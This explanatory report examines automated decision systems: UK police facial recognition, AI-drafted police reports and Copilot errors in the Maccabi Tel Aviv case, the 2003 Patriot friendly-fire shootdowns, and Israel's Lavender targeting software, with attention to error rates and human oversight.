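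The ICO's audits also found more problems with stored-photo searches than with live cameras. Biometric Update's *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition* says Greater Manchester Police lacked a policy for using the national database. At the Met, the ICO made 29 recommendations and marked three as urgent, all of them about stored-photo searches, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*. The ICO couldn't confirm, for example, that investigators were following the rules on how long to keep the images they search with. It still rated the Met's data protection as "reasonable" for both technologies.

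### The police case and the critics' case

Police defend live facial recognition mainly by pointing to arrests. The Metropolitan Police (the Met) made more than 2,100 arrests using it between the start of 2024 and April 2026. The commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, says in the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* that those arrested include people wanted for rape, domestic abuse and child sexual offences. The Met says the system produced 12 false alerts in 2025, none of which led to an arrest. It says it scanned more than three million faces that year, while other reports give 4.2 million. Either total implies a false-positive rate of about one in 250,000 or lower. Police also stress that the system immediately deletes the faces of people who don't match and that an officer makes the final decision.

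These arrests are evidence of a real benefit, but they don't show how many of those people the police would have caught without the cameras. The Home Office also credits the Croydon cameras with a 10.5% fall in overall crime in the area compared with the year before. Without a similar area for comparison, nobody can tell how much of that fall came from the cameras. The government keeps no central record of arrests or convictions that result from live facial recognition.

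Mike Neville, a former Met detective who founded a unit of officers with exceptional memories for faces, thinks the hope of saving manpower has made the police too enthusiastic about facial recognition. He obtained figures showing that the Met identified 10,431 suspects from images in the year to March 2025, only 2,126 of them by software. The figures are a fair argument for keeping the human specialists, but they don't show that the software performs badly, because people may have identified many suspects before anyone ran a search.

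The privacy group Big Brother Watch points out in *The Met Police's use of live facial recognition branded "chilling" by campaigners* that most people the Met's cameras flagged were not wanted for arrest. This fits the Met's figures, since 962 arrests is fewer than half of 2,077 alerts. The other alerts were not necessarily mistakes, because police also look for people they only want to check on. At the 2026 Carnival, for example, they used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested 7 of them for breaching their conditions.

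The critics' strongest objections would apply even if the software never made a mistake. Big Brother Watch compares walking past the cameras to taking part in a police line-up, because everyone has to submit to an identity check without being suspected of anything. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* reports that twelve rights groups want police to use live cameras only for narrow purposes, such as threats to life, serious crimes and missing people, and want a judge or another independent body to approve each deployment. Answering the charge of premature deployment with better test results would still leave open how much of this surveillance a free society should accept.

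### More cameras before the law

Thompson and Big Brother Watch's director, Silkie Carlo, asked the High Court to rule that the Met's policy left officers too much discretion, the argument that had succeeded in *Bridges*. By then the Met had narrowed its policy. Big Brother Watch explains in *The fight against facial recognition isn't over* that from September 2024 the force could no longer add people to a watchlist merely because they were victims or associates of someone else on it.

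The court dismissed the challenge on 21 April 2026. It held that the policy's criteria were clear enough to stop officers from acting on "whim, caprice, malice or predilection", according to Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case*. It said the claimants had only "faintly asserted" their argument about race, and that a discrimination claim with proper evidence might succeed. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that the system treats groups equally. Thompson said he would appeal. The Met has separately paid him a settlement.

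The government is now planning a law specifically on live facial recognition, which police have used without one since 2016. It held a consultation from December 2025 to February 2026 and published its response on 4 November. It intends to require that any deployment be proportionate and based on intelligence that wanted people could be in the area. Police technology would need rigorous independent testing for bias by age, sex and race. A new watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules.

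William Webster, the official who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the plan in the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he said the government had not specified who will judge whether a particular use works well enough, or whether the watchdog will have enough resources. The Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new rules, had still not reached Parliament on 17 November.

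Live facial recognition is expanding ahead of the bill. In January 2026 the government announced that the number of facial recognition vans would rise from 10 to 50, according to The Independent's *Live facial recognition nationwide rollout amid major policing reforms*. The Met plans to put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026 and extend them across the city from 2027. A House of Lords committee chair, Lord Foster, asked the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, why she had allowed this growth without proper legal underpinning. She replied that a legal basis already existed, but that a more robust framework was needed for consistent use across 43 forces, only about 18 of which used live facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*.

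In late November the Met also began a six-month trial in which 100 officers can use their phones to identify people on the spot (Privacy International, 2026). Merseyside Police, while assessing a similar tool, found that they held some 300,000 custody photographs overdue for deletion. Officers cannot judge from the Met's figures for its vans how often their phones will be wrong, because the pictures will differ and a search of custody photographs would cover far more faces than a van's watchlist.

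## Generative AI in police reports and intelligence

Generative AI is software that composes new text on request. Police use it to draft incident reports and also, sometimes without permission, to gather intelligence and prepare court papers. It runs on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a passage plausibly. A plausible sentence can still be false, and developers call made-up details hallucinations. An officer checking a face match only has to judge whether two pictures show the same person, but generative AI can produce pages of text in which any sentence may be wrong.

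### From body camera to signed report

Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, announced Draft One in April 2024. According to 404 Media's *Here Is What Axon’s Bodycam Report Writing AI Looks Like*, it used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Speech recognition software transcribes the camera's audio, and the language model turns the transcript into a narrative. Axon says officers can have a draft within five minutes of the end of a recording. The model is instructed to leave a bracketed placeholder where it lacks a detail, such as a suspect's height. The officer must review the draft, fill in what is missing and sign off on its accuracy before submitting it.

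The ACLU (2024) warned that speech recognition makes mistakes when the audio is garbled and sometimes produces words no one said, and that the language model then adds errors of its own. If a suspect says "I didn't hit him" and the software transcribes it as "I did hit him", the draft will report a confession in grammatical prose, with no sign that the audio was bad.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, points out that the product also doesn't use the video. If an officer shouts "stop resisting" at a man who is lying still, the draft is based only on the officer's words.

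The placeholders, which Axon presents as a protection against hallucinations, do not help when the model invents a detail instead of marking a gap. Officers can also delete a placeholder without supplying the information. The main protection is therefore the officer's own reading of the draft. The City of Boulder, Colorado, whose police use Draft One, acknowledges that the tool's narratives can contain mistakes and relies on officers to catch them.

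A mistake missed in this reading can affect a criminal case long afterwards. Prosecutors who were not at the scene use the report to decide on charges, and a defendant may plead guilty before anyone compares the report with the recording. If the case goes to trial, the officer may reread the report before testifying and repeat an invented detail under oath.

Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs' association, told a police conference in 2026 that officers must be able to defend every statement they sign. Automation bias can make this harder. Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* reports his warning that an officer may check the first few AI drafts closely and then, after dozens of good ones, stop reading carefully enough to notice an invented fact.

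He was especially concerned about reports on the use of force, because a court needs to know what the officer perceived, and a language model did not perceive the event. In a lawsuit over immigration enforcement in Chicago, federal judge Sara Ellis questioned agents' credibility after evidence emerged that at least one had used ChatGPT to help prepare a use-of-force report. She also found discrepancies between official accounts and video. An appeals court later vacated her preliminary injunction because the dispute had become moot, so the case set no binding rule on AI-written reports.

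### Does it save time?

Axon advertises Draft One with a testimonial from police in Fort Collins, Colorado, who said it cut report-writing time by 82%. That would appeal to a short-staffed department. East Palo Alto, California, had budgeted for 36 officers but was eight short, KQED reported. KQED also quoted a claim that freeing 20–25% of officers' day would be like adding almost 20% to a force overnight. If that were true, Draft One would give East Palo Alto's remaining 28 officers the capacity of five or six more, for about $40,000 a year. The city's police chief, Jeff Liu, was more cautious, saying it would be a win if Draft One sped up reports without compromising accuracy.

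Even if Draft One halved the time spent writing reports, it would free the claimed 20% of a ten-hour shift only if an officer normally spent four hours of that shift on reports.

The best evidence on speed comes from a randomised trial in the patrol division of the Manchester, New Hampshire, police department, with a sample of 85 and a plan registered in advance. In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) compared how long officers with and without access to Draft One took between starting a report and filing it, and found no improvement.

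Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* reports that Ian Adams, a former police officer, had expected the software to save time but distrusted the 82% figure because it came from officers' own estimates. In his trial, according to Techdirt, many Manchester officers thought Draft One had made them faster, but the time stamps showed it hadn't. They had spent the time removing irrelevant material, correcting inaccuracies and adding important facts missing from the draft.

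One department's trial can't show what every force would find, and newer models may need less correction. But police in Anchorage, Alaska, had a similar experience. They tried Draft One for three months and dropped it because it did not save them the significant time they had hoped for, according to Alaska Public Media's *Anchorage police not moving forward with using AI to write reports* (2024). The deputy chief said that reviewing the drafts used up some of the time saved. Police in Grover Beach, California, dropped it after a free 90-day trial because they thought $65 per officer per month was too expensive. One user there thought it had saved a little time.

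The time saved depends on how carefully officers check AI drafts. Suppose an officer would need 35 minutes to type a report on a 30-minute incident. Skimming the draft for two minutes saves most of that time, but replaying the whole recording to verify it saves almost none. Thorne's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* describes the same trade-off for AI in criminal cases generally. A department that reports a very large saving should find out whether its officers are still checking their drafts.

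### An unknown error rate and a missing draft

No one appears to have published an error rate for Draft One. The Manchester trial revealed inaccuracies, but it measured speed and did not establish how many remained in signed reports. Axon ran its own study of report quality with 24 outside experts, including district attorneys and police commanders, according to Police Magazine. Experts can judge whether a narrative is clear and complete, but they can't spot a well-written invention without comparing the narrative with the recording.

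A useful evaluation would take a large random sample of reports, count the false statements in each draft, and count how many remained after the officer signed. Suppose 2% of drafts contained a serious false statement and officers corrected 90% of those drafts. In a department that filed 20,000 reports a year, officers would still sign about 40 with a serious error. Both percentages are hypothetical, and a police chief cannot know the real ones without an evaluation.

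Police agencies have begun using these tools without waiting for such numbers. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), a paper on a similar system, describes a pilot with 326 police agencies and calls the initial feedback promising. Feedback is a poor substitute for measurement, as the Manchester officers' mistaken impression of their own speed shows.

Draft One's design makes independent evaluation harder. EFF obtained public records from dozens of police agencies and found that Draft One offered no meaningful way to audit its use and did not keep the original AI draft after the officer had finished with it. A body-camera recording may show that a statement in a signed report is false, but EFF says no record shows whether the officer or the AI introduced it. An officer who lied can therefore blame the software, and an officer who trusted a bad draft can't prove where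 the mistake came from.

Some prosecutors have refused to accept AI-drafted reports, but this protects their cases only if officers disclose that they used AI. California law now requires disclosure and the retention of drafts. Retention is more useful for measuring errors, because a defence lawyer or an auditor can compare the draft, the signed report and the recording. The comparison can also show when an officer didn't check the draft carefully, although keeping drafts doesn't make officers read them more carefully.

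### The football match that never happened

In Britain, errors generated by Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose assistant rather than a specialised police product, reached a police intelligence report. On 16 October 2025, Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, a panel that advises the council on event safety, decided to exclude visiting supporters from the match between the local club Aston Villa and the Israeli team Maccabi Tel Aviv. The match went ahead without them on 6 November. The panel acted mainly on the advice of West Midlands Police, whose decisive concern was disorder around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam a year earlier.

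The force's report for another meeting of the group on 24 October said that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but there was no such match. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, reports that someone at the force told his inspectors the claim came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination". Sir Andy Cooke was then the chief inspector of constabulary, who reviews how well police forces work.

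The invented match can't have caused the original ban, because it appeared eight days later. It could have helped keep the ban in place, since the group's chair had said the group would use the new report to reconsider the matter. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by Parliament's Home Affairs Committee, also found that a letter the force sent on 10 October, six days before the ban, already contained other questionable claims, some of them from an AI search. Cooke found that officers did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies when they briefed the group on 16 October, but he thought the commanders would have had those inaccuracies in mind when they made their recommendation.

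AI was only part of the problem. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report of 24 October. The report said that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river, but Dutch police said that one Maccabi supporter had been thrown into a canal, apparently by a pro-Palestinian group. It also said that 5,000 officers had been deployed in Amsterdam. Dutch police put the number at 1,200, and the chief constable, Craig Guildford, later described the 5,000 as a "professional assumption".

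Cooke concluded that the force had shown confirmation bias by favouring information that supported what it already believed. He found no evidence that antisemitism had influenced its recommendation. Some of the material had bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. Anyone could have caught the invented match by looking up West Ham's past fixtures, but people see little reason to check a claim that fits their conclusion.

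Guildford twice gave Parliament the wrong explanation. On 1 December he denied that the match came from AI and blamed "social media scraping". On 6 January 2026 he said the force did not use AI and the error came from a Google search. Six days later he admitted in a letter to the committee that the source was Copilot, and said he had honestly believed his earlier answer, based on advice. The committee concluded that he had not intentionally misled it, but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". Evidence from the force suggested that the staff had used Copilot without authorisation and had not initially told him.

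On 14 January the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said she no longer had confidence in Guildford, the first such declaration about a police chief in two decades, according to The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026). Guildford retired two days later, blaming a "political and media frenzy". The local police and crime commissioner could have sacked him but did not, and he was expected to receive his full pension, according to The Independent's *Ex-West Midlands Police chief could still face conduct probe despite retirement*. *Police chief who presided over Maccabi-Villa scandal walked away from job* (Wood, 2026) reported that he left with almost £60,000.

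The inquiry continued after Guildford retired. In August 2026 the police conduct watchdog, the IOPC, announced that it was investigating him, a senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two other senior officers for possible misconduct. The staff member allegedly found the inaccurate information through AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The investigations do not necessarily mean that disciplinary proceedings will follow.

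The force says it has since barred AI from similar intelligence work. In September the inspectorate recommended that chief constables introduce robust quality checks on any intelligence product or risk assessment prepared with AI, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026).

### Copilot in criminal cases

British police officers have used Copilot in cases where someone's liberty was at stake. In *R v Jerome Gibson*, decided in September 2026, the Court of Appeal heard the case of a man sentenced to 44 months for offences that included threatening someone with a blade. A police officer had uploaded the victim's interview to Copilot and asked for the most impactful statement possible, one that would meet the higher harm category for sentencing and achieve "the highest sentence". Dolan and Hill (2026) note in *AI-generated statements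 condemned by the Court of Appeal* that the resulting statement drew on what the victim had said.

A test for hallucinations might therefore have missed the problem. Every fact in such a statement could come from the interview, even though the officer had chosen the wording and emphasis to lengthen the defendant's sentence. The court would believe it was reading the victim's own account of the harm.

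The IOPC (2026) is also investigating a Derbyshire detective for alleged gross misconduct. The force had authorised Copilot in May 2025 for drafting reports and summarising information, provided nobody entered operational, sensitive or personal data. The detective allegedly entered such data and used AI to create policy decisions, assess risk and justify decisions. No one has been charged, but Thorne writes that a Derbyshire detective is under criminal investigation over AI-created evidential material and that several rape convictions are under review.

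*UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported in June that police in England and Wales had paused the use of AI in court statements over concerns about accuracy. Alex Murray, who heads the national Police.AI centre, has told forces to slow down and assess these systems properly before using them in criminal justice work. In October the IOPC warned police chiefs that officers trying to save time could commit misconduct without knowing it. Its director general, Rachel Watson, said it would be concerning if some forces still had no AI policy.

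## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Patriot's software applied rules engineers had written rather than patterns learned from data, so it was not AI in the modern sense. But it automated the decision to fire, and it should have been easier to test than a learned system because engineers could read its rules. British and American investigators also published summaries of what went wrong.

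### How Patriot identified a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a van from which a small crew controls them. The radar follows each object in the sky as a track. Software classifies each track by comparing its flight path and other characteristics with stored criteria for different threats. One threat is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals and may therefore fly straight at the battery.

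The battery also sends a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The software treats the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile, but a friendly aircraft may also not reply because its equipment has failed.

Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began studying the system in the late 1970s, describes the automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017) as mostly all-or-nothing, because it gives the crew few points at which to influence an engagement. Engineers had adapted this mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more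 likely.

The Army originally told units not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot had to stop Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles that arrive too fast for a person to control each step of the response. The Army claimed to have intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds, but congressional auditors later put the success rate at 9%, according to Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003). Hawley writes that the Army's pride in its performance led to complacency and unwarranted trust in the automatic mode.

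### The Tornado

Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A symbol on a Patriot crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them, and they received no reply to their identification friend-or-foe (IFF) query. The crew fired in self-defence, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator. They had about a minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than 10 seconds. The two figures may be measured from different starting points.

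The British board of inquiry identified eight contributing factors. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the board thought they should have been limited to the known Iraqi threat. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

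The crew had also learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats rather than Iraqi ones, and did not focus on spotting false alarms. The board concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the misidentification on the failed IFF equipment. It found no negligence by the crew and disciplined nobody, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British explanation is more useful for preventing another accident, because repairing one aircraft's equipment would not protect the next pilot whose IFF failed while flying a path that met the same broad criteria.

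### The F/A-18

UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, named Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns in his last email home. On 2 April a Patriot shot down his F/A-18 near Karbala, in central Iraq, and killed him.

After the Tornado's loss, some units left Patriot in automatic mode but switched their launchers to standby, so commanders could double-check before anything fired. On 2 April a battery reported an incoming ballistic missile to its command centre, and a second battery soon did the same. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that these reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the threat was real. But two batteries using the same kind of radar and software can make the same mistake, just as a witness can be misled by the same resemblance that produced a false match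 in a face search.

Hawley reports that the officer in charge at the command centre then gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to go from standby to ready fired at the track. The officer either did not know about the setting or forgot it under pressure.

Central Command's summary broadly supports this account. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the summary's finding that the centre ordered a battery "to launch status" without following the proper procedures.

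The two accounts differ on what the radar had detected. Central Command said the operators had mistaken White's aircraft for a missile, but did not explain how. Hawley says electromagnetic interference had created a false track and no missile existed. The interceptor, which has its own seeker for the final approach, homed in on the F/A-18 instead. If Hawley is right, better software for telling aircraft from missiles might not have saved White, because the original track did not come from his aircraft.

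Central Command said that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley reports that an Army board had recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army had trained them to do.

### Nine missiles and three mistakes

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It judged eight of Patriot's nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles successful and the ninth probably successful. It also counted three friendly-fire incidents. In the third, the crew of a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile system. According to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, the Patriot had mistakenly tracked the aircraft but had not fired at it.

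These counts produce very different error rates, depending on the denominator:

| Measure | Count | Share | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly aircraft shot down, per engagement | 2 of 11 | 18% | 2% to 52% |
| Friendly aircraft shot down or tracked as hostile, per engagement or incident | 3 of 12 | 25% | 5% to 57% |
| Friendly aircraft shot down, per coalition flight | 2 of 41,000 | 0.005% | 0.0006% to 0.018% |

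The ranges are wide because the counts are small. They also assume that the events were independent, which is doubtful because the Tornado's loss had already changed how crews operated by the time White was killed. The 18% figure depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Patriot had intercepted 90 missiles and made the same two mistakes, the share would have been about 2%.

The figures illustrate the base-rate problem. The Defense Science Board estimated 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile engaged. With so few real targets, one fatal mistake in about 20,000 flights was enough to make nearly a fifth of Patriot's engagements wrong. Ordinary exercises could easily fail to reveal such a rare error. At that rate, an exercise with 1,000 flights would have about a 95% chance of no shootdowns.

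The Defense Science Board blamed the Patriot's procedures, displays and software, whose largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack rather than a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board also found that air defence systems shared too little information and that the encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system had performed very poorly. Many training exercises had already exposed the IFF problem, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had the resolve to fix it.

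### Hawley's explanation

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory to find out how the shootdowns had become almost inevitable. The researchers read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train.

Operational tests before the 2003 shootdowns had shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks. The developers had not fully fixed the problem in later software, and the crews' training did not include the warnings about it. Hawley writes that everyone assumed operators would compensate for the known faults, but nobody had tested whether they could.

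Testers had found this fault before anyone died, which complicates the argument about premature deployment. But nobody had established how often the crew and software together would fail in airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, so Patriot was still immature for this use after 19 years in service.

The Army's training also made crews unlikely to catch the errors. After 1991 the Army gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. Its own board of inquiry criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement. Crews could perform the drills well and still have little idea what to do when the screen was wrong, which encouraged automation bias.

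Hawley does not think better training would solve the whole problem, because people are bad at supervising machines that usually work. Vane described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." After hours without trouble, an operator must notice that something is wrong, work out what is happening and intervene before the missile launches. Automation also gives operators less practice at controlling the system themselves, even though they need more expertise to correct it. Hawley concludes that a system supervised by a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

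Hawley had warned the Army about this in a 1992 paper, so he had a personal stake in the explanation. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised training that taught crews to trust the system. His case is weaker on how much difference better supervision would have made. Two shootdowns cannot show how many accidents better crews would prevent, and Hawley concedes that his field is much better at predicting what kinds of errors people will make than how many.

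### The case for automatic fire

Patriot's defenders can point to the nine missiles. The Defense Science Board called its missile defence a "substantial success" and found that none of the attacking ballistic missiles caused damage or loss of life among coalition forces. The U.S. Army (2004) said the system had "undoubtedly saved many lives". The number of lives saved is hard to estimate because nobody knows what the missiles would have hit.

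The Army also claimed a perfect interception record. Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, a think tank, called this "a wild twisting of the facts" because an Army report had documented 23 Iraqi launches, according to *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003). But some of those missiles did not need intercepting. According to *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, Central Command told Arms Control Today that Patriot crews had left six alone because of where they were going to land.

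Requiring human approval for every shot is also risky. After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this to be practical. Patriot units fired no more shots in that war, and fortunately Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles. Hawley supports a high level of automation against a mass missile attack, which could overwhelm a crew that tried to control every engagement.

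One compromise, allowing automatic fire only against ballistic missiles, might have saved the Tornado, which Patriot had classified as an anti-radiation missile. It would not have saved White, because any rule based on the type of threat relies on the software to identify that threat correctly, and Patriot classified the false track as a ballistic missile.

### Fixes and further tests

The RAF inquiry recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The US Army added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent before Patriot engages a track (*Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Trainers began to cover incidents like those in Iraq and to teach crews how to question the system's classifications.

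The Army wrote a software update, PDB-6, to correct many of the faults seen in Iraq, and tested it alongside a new command post intended to give crews a better picture of the airspace. Friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent" in the test, according to Hawley. The crews were poorly trained for the test, so no one could tell from the results whether problems came from the software or from poor preparation. Testers also rewrote parts of the exercise to work around the crews' weaknesses, which made the test even less informative.

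Hawley's team nevertheless faced "enormous pressure" to support the update's conditional release, on the promise that the Army would fix the problems later. The request for release mostly did not address the problems with human performance and training. After a later test, the Pentagon's director of operational testing concluded that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

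The Army tested another update, PDB-7, between May 2012 and January 2013, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office. In 2017 Hawley wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of Patriot's software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script and crews faced situations they had not trained for. The Army had still not substantially lengthened the crews' training.

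## Israel's Lavender system in Gaza

Lavender is software that scores Gaza's residents by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Israeli intelligence officers reportedly decided quickly whether to approve the people it named for bombing because there were so many of them, whereas a Patriot crew had to decide quickly because a missile might be about to hit it. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign group, calls Lavender a data processing system rather than an autonomous weapon because a person separately decides whether to strike.

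The journalist Yuval Abraham revealed Lavender in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. For the investigation, reprinted as Transcend Media Service's *‘Lavender’* (2024), he interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to generate targets. All six are anonymous, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny much of what they said. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* acknowledges that outsiders can't fully check the claims without access to the military's systems.

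### From a score to a strike

Lavender learns from data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looks for the same characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gives nearly everyone a score from 1 to 100. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scores above it becomes a potential target.

Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist who has studied the press investigations, describes Lavender's method as positive-unlabelled learning in *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“* (2026), an interview with him and the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock. The training data for this method labels some people as members but nobody as innocent. Software trained this way may learn what members have in common without learning to tell a member from his brother or colleague, who may call the same people.

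The commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit, described a similar "target machine" in a 2021 book. His examples of incriminating characteristics include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. The book doesn't name Lavender, so Lavender's real inputs may differ. If they are similar, the war would make innocent people look more suspicious, because bombing forces families to move and to borrow one another's phones.

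Lavender marks people, whereas another Israeli system, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposes buildings as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said the process of finding targets in Gaza, which once yielded 50 a year, yielded 100 in a single day in May 2021. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) calculates this as a 72,900% increase, but only by assuming that the daily pace could last all year. According to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), the military said that Gospel helped reduce civilian casualties, while critics called it unproven. To prove its claim, the military would have to compare civilian deaths from strikes with and without Gospel.

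A third tool, called "Where's Daddy?", tracks people on Lavender's list and alerts an officer when one of them seems to have entered his family's home. The officers said the army preferred to strike there because a man was easier to find at home.

The army wanted a machine to identify targets because it had changed its policy on whom it could bomb at home. In earlier wars, the only militants it bombed in their homes were senior commanders, and analysts spent a long time confirming each man's rank, address and movements. After Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel on October 7, 2023, the army decided that it could bomb any member of Hamas's military wing at home. It had not routinely tracked junior members, so it had no list of them. One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said superiors shouted at his team to bring them more targets.

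### What the 10% figure measures

At first Lavender was only an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked, and judged 90% of them to be affiliated with Hamas. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people, so a 10% error rate would mean it wrongly marked 3,700.

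The 10% is the share of flags that were wrong, so Lavender's precision was 90%. Its false-positive rate, the share of non-members it flagged, would have been about 0.16%, or 3,700 of the roughly 2.27 million residents who were not members by this count.

Unlike many of the police departments described earlier, the army measured an error rate before it relied on the lists, but its sample was too small to give a precise figure. If staff checked 300 people and found 30 errors, the true error rate could plausibly be from 7% to 14%, or roughly 2,600 to 5,100 of the 37,000. How the army drew the sample and used the result adds much more uncertainty.

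Officers kept changing the threshold score at which Lavender marked someone as a target. B. said that on days when they ran out of targets, they attacked people with lower scores. The error rate in a sample drawn at a high threshold doesn't establish the rate among people added when officers lower it. Suppose Lavender marked 20,000 people at the threshold the staff had checked, 10% of them wrongly, and 17,000 more at a lower threshold, 40% of them wrongly. It would then have marked 8,800 of 37,000 people wrongly, or 24%.

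The error rate also depends on how membership is defined. Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. B. said when officers defined membership more broadly, Lavender began to mark police officers and civil defence staff. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally broad definition, they would have counted a listed rescue worker as correct.

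According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. Staff could have confirmed that a phone number belonged to a member without noticing that someone else now carried the phone. It is also unclear whether they knew that Lavender had marked everyone in the sample. If they did, automation bias may have made them too quick to agree with it.

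Nobody can convert the 3,700 into a number of deaths, because the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list. B. said the army killed "thousands of people" this way. Another officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior members lasted only a week or two before the army stopped it, mainly to save bombs. If so, the bombing ended at about the time the army approved Lavender's lists, which is hard to reconcile with other officers' accounts of using those lists afterwards. The sources also said the army stopped checking whom it had killed in strikes on junior targets, so it lost its best chance to measure the error rate in use.

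### A check that takes 20 seconds

The sources said that before the military bombed the home of a supposed junior member of an armed group, an officer only had to confirm that the target was a man, because the groups have no women in their military wings. B. said he listened for a male voice, spent about 20 seconds on each target, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The 20 seconds is his own estimate, but other sources described the same check.

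This check could catch a wrongly marked woman but not a wrongly marked man. If a Hamas member had given his phone to his brother, the officer would hear a man's voice and approve the strike.

Automation bias is only part of the explanation. The officers reportedly did not have to look at the intelligence behind a name, because army procedure was to trust the software.

A fuller check was possible but slow. Officers could check 37,000 people in about 206 hours of work if they spent 20 seconds on each. Spending an hour on each would take 37,000 hours, or 37 days for 100 analysts working ten hours a day. One source defended the 20-second checks, saying that in war there was no time to build a case against every target, so the army had to accept some mistakes.

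B. defended the system differently, saying he trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may be right about the soldier, and it is not known how often grieving analysts would err if they chose junior targets by hand. But the army had no list of junior members before the war and probably could not have marked most of these men without software. Even if Lavender had a lower error rate than people would have had, it could have put far more innocent people in danger.

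### The Israeli military's reply

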